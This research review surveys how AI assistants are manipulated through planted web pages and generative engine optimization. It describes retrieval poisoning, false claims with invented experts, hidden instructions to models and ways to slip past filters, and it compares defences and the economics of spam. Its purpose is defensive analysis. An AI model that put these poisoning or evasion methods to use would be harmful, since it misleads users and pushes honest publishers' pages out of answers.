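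Three planted pages may also be enough to outnumber the correct answers, because many honest pages don't answer the question. In the Google results that Shen and colleagues collected, only 26% of the excerpts for RealtimeQA contained the correct answer, compared with 31% for Natural Questions and 19% for a trivia set. At a rate of 26%, only about two of the seven honest pages would answer the question about the dog, fewer than the three planted ones. Full pages would probably contain the answer more often, because Google often cuts the excerpts short.

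To test attacks with several planted pages, Shen and colleagues replaced the unhelpful excerpts with reworded copies of helpful ones. When four in ten pages were planted, ReliabilityRAG answered about 52% of the RealtimeQA questions correctly and RobustRAG about 26%. Both would probably do worse on normal search results, which include unhelpful excerpts.

### One owner with many votes

Both guarantees hold only if the number of planted pages stays below a limit, and one person can own any number of pages. Link farms exploited the same weakness in PageRank. Stoner paid $12 for 6nimmt.com, so six domains at that price would cost $72. Getting all six into the top ten is much harder, and both research teams rely on the search engine to prevent it. But the GEO network that Tang and colleagues investigated had thousands of accounts on platforms that assistants already read, and the Pravda network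 has about 150 sites.

Counting sources therefore protects an assistant only if the sources are independent. RobustRAG currently groups pages that are next to each other in the ranking, but an operator could enforce independence by putting all the pages that seem to have the same owner into one group. The manufacturer's six pages would then get one vote against the four honest pages. The same rule could give one vote to a news agency story that ten papers reprinted, since ten copies are no more reliable than one.

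Similar text is one sign of a common origin. TrustRAG, another defence in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, clusters the retrieved passages by similarity to find suspicious ones, then asks the model to resolve any remaining conflicts. On the original Natural Questions collection, it reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate from 62% to 5%. RobustRAG reduced it only to 31%, which isn't surprising when planted passages take most of the five places. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current defences don't give robust protection, but TrustRAG kept the success rate of all 13 attacks at 6% or less on that collection.

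However, the attackers in that test weren't trying to evade TrustRAG. Shen and colleagues argue that planted passages needn't resemble one another, since an attacker can make them look like honest ones. A chatbot can write six articles in six styles almost as easily as six copies. Honest pages that answer the same question also resemble one another, so an operator who groups pages by similarity alone could undercount independent sites that agree.

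### Two definitions of manipulation

Voting can't help if the manipulated page contains the same claims as the other pages and is just more likely to be cited. Two 2026 studies tested filters against GEO but differ on whether such a page is manipulative.

*Counter-GEO-Bench* (Zheng, Zhao and Yang, 2026) counts a page as manipulated only if it contains a false claim. The benchmark has 247 questions with five web pages each. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote one of the pages in two ways. The first version has a clearer structure and a more authoritative tone but the same facts, and counts as legitimate. The second has the same changes plus a false claim, often supported by invented experts or studies.

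Without a defence, the false claim succeeded 55.7% of the time on average across three models. Answers that hedged or also gave the truth counted as half a success. Three general-purpose safety filters lowered this rate only to between 51% and 54%. Two of them check for harmful or forbidden content, which a calm article with a wrong fact doesn't contain. The third checks whether the answer matches the retrieved pages, and an answer that copies a false claim from one of those pages does match.

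One of the filters, Granite Guardian, made Llama 4's answers worse for 74 questions and better for 57. Zheng and colleagues think it sometimes removed legitimate passages that contradicted the false claim. ReliabilityRAG would remove such passages more thoroughly if the passages supporting the false claim won its vote.

They also built their own filter, C-GEO Guard, which reduced the success rate to 29.2%. It is a small model trained to distinguish pages rewritten with false claims from honest pages, including equally polished ones. It compares each passage with typical examples of eight kinds of manipulation and blocks close matches. The table shows its performance on passages not used in training.

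| Setting | Manipulated passages caught | Ordinary passages blocked | Honest optimized passages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (used in the benchmark) | 64.6% | 2.6% | 1.5% |
| Looser | 89.5% | 10.7% | 9.0% |

In the benchmark, the filter blocked 2.3% of ordinary passages. At that rate, an answer that draws on 12 honest passages would lose at least one about a quarter of the time. If one passage in a hundred were manipulated, about four in five of the passages the filter blocked would be honest. Users would hardly notice, since blocking honest passages changed the accuracy of answers by only 0.2 percentage points on average. Most of the harm would fall on the owners of the honest pages that were blocked.

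C-GEO Guard detects manipulated pages by how they are written and doesn't check whether their claims are true. When GPT-5.5 rewrote the pages with the same instructions, the filter still reduced the success rate from 55.7% to 22.1%. With independently written instructions, it reduced the rate only from 50.6% to 34.4%. Zheng and colleagues didn't test attackers who know about the filter. They offer it for download to users who agree to use it for defensive research, so an attacker who obtained a copy could revise a page until it passed.

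*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) treats a rewritten page as an attack even if all its facts are unchanged. The researchers argue that optimization and manipulation differ in intent, not in method. In their tests, each question had ten candidate pages, one of them rewritten, and an attack counted as successful if the answer cited the rewritten page.

GEO Defender has two parts. The first is a ranking model trained to place original pages above rewritten versions. It passes the five highest-ranked pages to the assistant. The second is a list of rules about which sources to trust. Another language model compiled the rules from earlier successes and failures, and the assistant receives them with every question.

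Across five recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, GEO Defender reduced the average success rate from 50.3% to 6.2%. A fixed warning about manipulated sources reduced it only to 47.0%. A perplexity filter made almost no difference, and it flagged a larger share of the honest pages (4.5%) than of the rewritten ones (2.4%).

The drop to 6.2% overstates the defence's benefit, because the success rate includes citations that the page would have earned without any rewriting. The ordinary ranking model put 56% of the rewritten pages in the top five, and a page picked at random from ten would get there half the time. GEO Defender therefore removes much more than the unfair advantage from rewriting, and nearly eliminates accurate pages from the answers because of how they are written.

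Li and colleagues report that answers with GEO Defender cited 94% as many honest pages as answers to the same questions without an attack. But this figure excludes rewritten pages, which they always count as attacks. If a gardening charity asked a chatbot to tidy up its accurate advice, Counter-GEO-Bench would treat it as a legitimate publisher, while Li and colleagues would treat it as an attacker. A ranking model can't detect the charity's intentions, so for an assistant's users it makes more sense to define an attack by whether the page makes a false claim.

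### Cost, harm and attackers who know the defence

The table compares the four methods. The accuracy figures for RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG are for RealtimeQA with GPT-4o-mini, and the extra work is based on ten retrieved pages.

| Method | Extra work per question | Harm to honest pages | Attacker who knows the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG | Up to ten extra answers | Outvotes minority views; 6 points less accurate without an attack | Provably safe for some questions, mostly with one planted page in ten |
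| ReliabilityRAG | Ten extra answers and up to 45 comparisons; 0.3–0.4 seconds | Removes minority views; 1 point less accurate without an attack | "A or B" got planted pages selected more often but didn't reduce accuracy |
| C-GEO Guard | A small classifier run on every passage | Blocks about 2% of honest passages | No test |
| GEO Defender | A small ranking model and a longer prompt | Demotes accurate pages if their owners optimized them | No test, though it also worked against four rewriting methods it wasn't trained on |

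The times for ReliabilityRAG come from small models on one powerful graphics processor, so a large commercial model might take longer. Most of the extra time goes to getting a separate answer from each page, and Shen and colleagues suggest using a smaller model for that step. As with other slow checks, an operator could reserve the vote for questions about products, health or money.

Any form of voting also penalizes a site that is right when most others are wrong. If nine gardening sites repeat an old safety recommendation and one reports that the regulator changed it last week, ReliabilityRAG would discard the only correct page. Shen and colleagues suggest that the assistant could summarize each view when several large sets of pages disagree. A single page wouldn't form such a set, so the assistant would also need to consider the page's date and source.

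### What a search engine knows about the pages

None of these four methods uses data on who owns a site, who links to it, how long it has existed or whether people visit it. Shen and colleagues use a page's search rank as a substitute, since search engines have spent more than two decades fighting manipulation. But their tests don't show how well this works. They reordered short excerpts from Google with a separate model that judges relevance, so a high position meant an excerpt matched the question well. They also chose the positions of the planted pages themselves.

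A large search engine could use its own records to weigh the votes. The manufacturer's six sites might all date from the same month, have hardly any visitors, and get links only from one another. A trust score like TrustRank's would then give their votes no weight. The records would also show whether a site had covered gardening for ten years or had switched to it from another subject last week. Identifying the owner is harder, since people can register domains through intermediaries, but sites that share servers, page designs or advertising accounts probably have the same owner.

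An assistant that relies on another company's search engine may receive only an ordered list of pages. Google's search service gave Shen and colleagues no reliability scores, so they made up weights that fall by 10% with each position. A smaller operator could replace some of the missing information with domain registration dates and with the public link graph and old page copies from Common Crawl. The operator would still have no record of what people click, and its link data would be weeks or months old.

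Better records wouldn't stop every planted page. If the manufacturer rented a page from each of six established gardening magazines, the pages would look like six independent sources.

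## What spam earns, what it costs, and measures outside the ranking algorithm

Renting a page from each of six magazines at $600 a page would cost the weedkiller manufacturer $3,600. That is worth paying only if the pages bring in enough sales before somebody removes them.

### When a planted page pays

A simple model of a planted page's profit is

profit = E × V × T − C

E is the number of times a day an assistant retrieves the page (exposures), V is the average value to the seller of one exposure, T is the number of days until somebody removes the page, and C is the cost of making or replacing it. *Show Me the Money*, by Kanich, Weaver and colleagues, calculates income from email spam more simply, as orders placed times revenue per order.

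Suppose, purely for illustration, that an assistant retrieves the manufacturer's article 50 times a day and names the weedkiller in 30% of its answers. One in 100 people who see the name buys the product, and each sale earns $10. Each retrieval is then worth 0.3 × 0.01 × $10 = 3 cents, and the article earns $1.50 a day. If it costs $20 and stays up for 60 days, it makes a $70 profit.

| Situation | Exposures a day | Value of each | Days online | Cost | Profit |
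|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 50 | 3¢ | 60 | $20 | $70 |
| Search engine demotes the page | 25 | 3¢ | 60 | $20 | $25 |
| Model names the product a third as often | 50 | 1¢ | 60 | $20 | $10 |
| Moderators find the page sooner | 50 | 3¢ | 10 | $20 | −$5 |
| Accounts and hosting cost more | 50 | 3¢ | 60 | $100 | −$10 |
| Exposures, value and days all halved | 25 | 1.5¢ | 30 | $20 | −$9 |

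Because the first three terms multiply, several mediocre defences can together make spam unprofitable. Halving one term still leaves a profit of $25, but halving all three cuts income by seven eighths.

Like demotion, blocklists and query rewriting reduce how often users see spam. Labels showing who wrote a claim reduce what spammers gain each time a user sees it. Nofollow similarly reduced the value of links in comments, but posting them cost so little that spammers continued.

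At a cost of $20, the article breaks even after C/(E × V) days, or about 13 days. The vendor that Liu and colleagues hired charged $14 for 13 posts, or about $1.08 each. A post at that price would break even in 17 hours. A page rented for $600 would take 400 days to break even, so renting makes sense only if the page gets many more exposures.

Raising a very low cost by even 40% achieves little. Google (2015) reported that it had made its accounts 30–40% more expensive on the black market by studying how criminals registered them in bulk. If a $1.08 post cost 40% more, it would break even only seven hours later.

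A page planted in training data earns the seller nothing until a model trained on it comes out, and the seller can't easily tell whether the page had any effect. A seller who wants sales this season would probably target retrieval data instead.

### Three banks behind most spam-advertised goods

A defender can also look for something the spammer needs and can't easily replace. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues did this for email spam in *Click Trajectories*. They collected nearly a billion web addresses, mostly from spam, between August and October 2010, visited the sites, and sorted the online shops by the affiliate programme behind them. An affiliate programme runs the shop, takes the payments and arranges delivery, while independent spammers bring in customers for a commission, typically 30–50% of each sale.

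The researchers then tried to place 120 orders for drugs, herbal products, replica luxury goods and software. Banks authorized 76 of them, and the researchers used the card records to identify which bank had collected the money for each seller.

| Resource | Share of spam using the largest provider | Replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Domain registration | Almost 40% | Under $1 per domain in bulk |
| Web hosting | Over 10% | From about $30 a month |
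| Payment processing | Over 60% | Days or weeks, plus setup fees |

Three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the goods advertised in the spam. That figure weights each programme by how much spam advertised it, not by sales. It also assumes that all of a programme's shops used the same bank, which the test orders mostly supported.

### What happened when sellers lost their accounts

Brand owners soon put the idea into practice by buying counterfeits of their own products, identifying the seller's bank account and complaining to the card network, which could fine the bank. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 25 drug and 15 software programmes for over two years, attempting 676 orders and completing 429. Whenever a programme stopped using an account, the researchers recorded what happened to their next order.

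| Next order | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further order succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints hardly changed how often a programme stopped taking payments altogether, but they forced most programmes to change banks. Changing banks is expensive because banks commonly hold back 10% of a high-risk seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines. A seller that loses its account will probably forfeit this money, which can exceed $1 million.

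Software sellers suffered more than drug sellers. No further order succeeded through 6 of the 16 software accounts that drew complaints, compared with 8 of the 44 that drew none. These numbers are small, but messages from inside the business are consistent with them. A member of a Russian-language forum wrote, "All OEM affiliate programs have closed," using the trade's term for counterfeit software. McCoy and colleagues credit the closures to a large software company that went after every programme and every new account the programmes opened. Complaints about drugs were less comprehensive, and the drug market was larger and more profitable.

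The surviving sellers adapted. Two software programmes kept their banks by dropping the complaining company's products. Some drug programmes demanded identity documents to keep out undercover buyers, but this also drove away customers. One affiliate reported that only about 10% of orders were going through. The share of drug payments filed under a false business category rose from roughly 10% in 2010 to nearly 70% two years later.

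### Why counterfeit handbags kept ranking

In *Search + Seizure*, Wang, Der and colleagues (2014) studied search spam for counterfeit luxury goods. From November 2013 to July 2014, they checked the top 100 Google results every day for 1,600 search terms covering 16 brands and product categories. They found 2.7 million results that led through 27,000 "doorway" domains to about 7,400 counterfeit shops. They also created 1,408 test orders without paying. Many shops number their orders consecutively, so the difference between two test order numbers gives an upper limit on how many real orders came between them.

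Google demoted some doorways and labelled others as possibly hacked. But it usually labelled only a site's home page, and the pages that led to the shops were often elsewhere. Brand owners got courts to seize domains, but seizing a domain cost 50 to 100 times as much as buying a new one. Seizures could take weeks, so brand owners filed for hundreds or thousands at once. A spammer could have a new domain ranking within about 24 hours. A handbag that cost $20 to make sold for $250, so one sale could pay for dozens of domains.

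Wang and colleagues concluded that demotion and seizure each worked in some instances, but that both would have to be much faster and more comprehensive to undermine the whole trade. They traced 58% of the bad results to 52 campaigns, which suggests that defenders would do better to target campaigns than individual shops, because there are far fewer of them. Payments might have been another weak point, since only three banks processed the researchers' purchases, but nobody had tested that in this market.

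### Where commercial GEO is vulnerable

Cutting off payments works when the product breaks the card networks' rules. It might work against some of the peptide sellers on Reddit, because Visa has classed drug sales as high risk since 2011. But most GEO clients sell legal products, and a bank is unlikely to close the weedkiller manufacturer's account over planted comments.

The vendors are easier to target. Tang and colleagues uncovered thousands of accounts by hiring a single vendor. A publishing platform or an AI company could routinely buy from vendors to expose their accounts, as brand owners did with counterfeits. If it closed the whole network of accounts each time, the vendor would have to replace thousands of accounts instead of a few $1 posts.

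The client is also easy to identify, because planted text has to name the product to be worth anything. A fine or a search penalty could cost the manufacturer far more than its posts did. But a rival could then buy posts in the manufacturer's name to get it punished, much as spammers could aim bad links at competitors before 2016. Requiring proof of who paid would prevent this, but often only a court or regulator could get a vendor's invoices.

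Sites funded by advertising depend on ad networks roughly as counterfeit shops depend on banks. *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) reports figures from the ad measurement company DoubleVerify on sites full of low-quality AI-generated text. The sites' monthly requests for networks to fill ad slots rose from 184 million in January 2026 to 834 million in September. If all the September slots were filled at an illustrative $1 per thousand, they would bring in $834,000 that month.

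These figures measure content farming in general and don't show that AI assistants cite the sites. An ad-supported page normally earns nothing when an assistant uses its text and the user never visits. The number of such sites grew more than fivefold in a year while their traffic quadrupled, so average traffic per site fell by at least a fifth. Advertisers could reduce the sites' income further by refusing to appear on them.

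Propaganda has no comparable weak point, because it doesn't depend on customers' payments passing through a bank. The publisher can keep losing money as long as a sponsor covers the bills, which can be small. At the $12 that Stoner paid for a domain, 150 domains like those of the Pravda network would cost $1,800. The US and the EU have sanctioned the Foundation to Battle Injustice, yet chatbots still repeated its stories in the Demos tests. Sanctions can make funding harder to obtain, but they don't keep a published page out of an assistant's results. Defenders against propaganda therefore have to work mainly on exposures and on how the model treats what it reads.

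### What Google's policy can do

Google's spam policy used to define spam as deceiving users or manipulating Google's systems "into ranking content highly". On 15 May 2026, Google added attempts "to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" to the definition, Schwartz reported in *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*. The rules otherwise stayed the same, but the new wording clearly covers a page that ranks poorly but gets its claim into an AI answer.

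Google can enforce the policy through software or human reviewers, as it does with other spam. Enforcement is a serious threat to an established manufacturer, which could lose its ordinary search traffic as well as its place in AI answers, but someone using a new domain has little to lose. The policy also doesn't apply to other companies' assistants.

Automated enforcement may take years. PPC Land notes that Google launched Penguin in 2012 but didn't fully deploy SpamBrain, its automated spam detection system, against link spam until December 2022. Paid mentions may be harder to detect than paid links, since an honest recommendation can use the same words.

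### Do the gains from optimization last?

If GEO didn't work, sellers would eventually stop paying for it. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested honest rewriting, such as improving the prose, adding statistics or putting a summary at the top. It used more than 1,900 queries in six areas, including shopping, video games and news, and measured how many places earlier an answer cited the rewritten text.

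With GPT-4o-mini, only 3 of 54 combinations of method and area gave a statistically significant improvement. The best was adding a summary to retail product descriptions, which moved the citation up by an average of 0.36 places. Putting a description first in the material the model read moved its citation up by 2.77 places. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, no rewriting method helped significantly. These are old models, and the benchmark didn't test false claims or hidden instructions. When Caville and colleagues let a model revise a page repeatedly and boast freely, the page did far better.

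The gains also shrank as more sellers adopted the same method, and approached zero when all ten did. Only one text can be cited first, so a seller gains only by displacing another. Nestaas and colleagues found that when sellers instead used instructions addressed to the model, they could end up worse off than if nobody had attacked.

Spam can increase even when the gains from it shrink, if pages become cheaper to maintain. Suppose answers about weedkillers are worth a total of $9,000 a month to the spammers who plant pages, however many pages there are. If maintaining a page costs $20 a month, they can keep up to 450 pages without losing money. If it costs $1, they can keep up to 9,000. The spammers as a group earn no more, but moderators and filters have twenty times as many pages to deal with.

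### Rewarding useful edits

A platform could instead try to make honest improvement more profitable than manipulation. *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine* (Xu, Guo and Xiong, 2026) simulates a contest in which a seller's software rewrites pages to win citations and the platform adjusts its defence after each round. When the platform only warned its model about manipulation, the rewritten pages accumulated unsupported claims and were worse than the originals within five rounds.

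Their alternative, called VCR, gives each page a score:

score = suspicion − λ × min(maximum credit, credit per fact × n)

How suspicious a page looks depends on how heavily the seller edited it and how closely it matches known manipulation patterns. The seller is rewarded for making facts more prominent if the earlier version of the page supports them, where n is the number of such facts and λ sets the strength of the reward. For example, an earbud seller gets credit for highlighting an eight-hour battery life that the old page supported, but not for adding "industry-leading". Pages with low scores come first in the material the model reads.

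Xu and colleagues report a "net" score that adds the share of a page's visibility that the defence removes to the page's final change in visibility. VCR had the highest net score in all nine combinations of three question sets and three models. Working backwards from the published results for shopping questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gives roughly these changes in visibility, compared with the original pages:

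| Defence | Rewritten pages, defence off | Rewritten pages, defence on | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning to the model | +1% | −2% | 0.7 |
| Removing suspicious pages | −1% | −51% | −0.6 |
| Deleting typical GEO phrases | −1% | 0% | −1.0 |
| VCR | +19% | +2% | 16.6 |

The pages were about as visible as before under VCR, the warning and phrase deletion. VCR's net score is large mainly because its sellers' rewrites would have gained 19% without a defence (first column), so it had more to remove. The quality ratings are better evidence that the incentive helps, but the gain is small. On a scale from 0 to 1, a language model rated the answers 0.520 with VCR and 0.506 to 0.515 with the other defences.

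VCR also checks facts only against the page's own earlier version. If the weedkiller manufacturer's original page falsely said that dogs can walk on a sprayed lawn immediately, moving that claim to the top could earn credit. When facts were checked against other websites instead, a simulated attacker could back its false claims by publishing a "support page". A new page has no earlier version, so an honest newcomer can't earn the reward.

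### A managed nuisance, or something worse

Email and web spam never stopped, but filters catch so much of it that most people rarely see any. AI search could reach a similar state. Assistants share search engines, so when an engine improves its filters, all the assistants that use it benefit. Sellers' gains also shrink as they compete with each other, and the effects of moderate defences multiply when they are combined.

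The comparison with email has limits. A filter can judge an email partly by its sender and the number of copies sent, but a planted comment may come from a real person's account and differ from every other comment. Replacing a deleted comment once took some effort, but a chatbot can now write a new one in seconds. Each planted comment that succeeds may also be more valuable, because a user who gets a single answer may simply buy the product it names.

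Both outcomes seem likely, for different questions. Manipulation will probably become a managed nuisance for popular products, because many people ask about them and a search company has plenty of complaints and rival pages to learn from. It has much less of this evidence for obscure questions and languages with few speakers. Spammers earn little from obscure questions, which limits commercial attacks but not propaganda, because propagandists don't need the money.

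The price of a planted post would be a practical measure of progress against commercial spam. Google judged its work on fake accounts partly by their black-market price. Researchers could similarly order posts from GEO vendors at regular intervals and record the price and how long the posts survive. If, in two years, $14 still buys 13 posts and assistants still repeat them within an hour, the defences will have done little to hurt the vendors' business.
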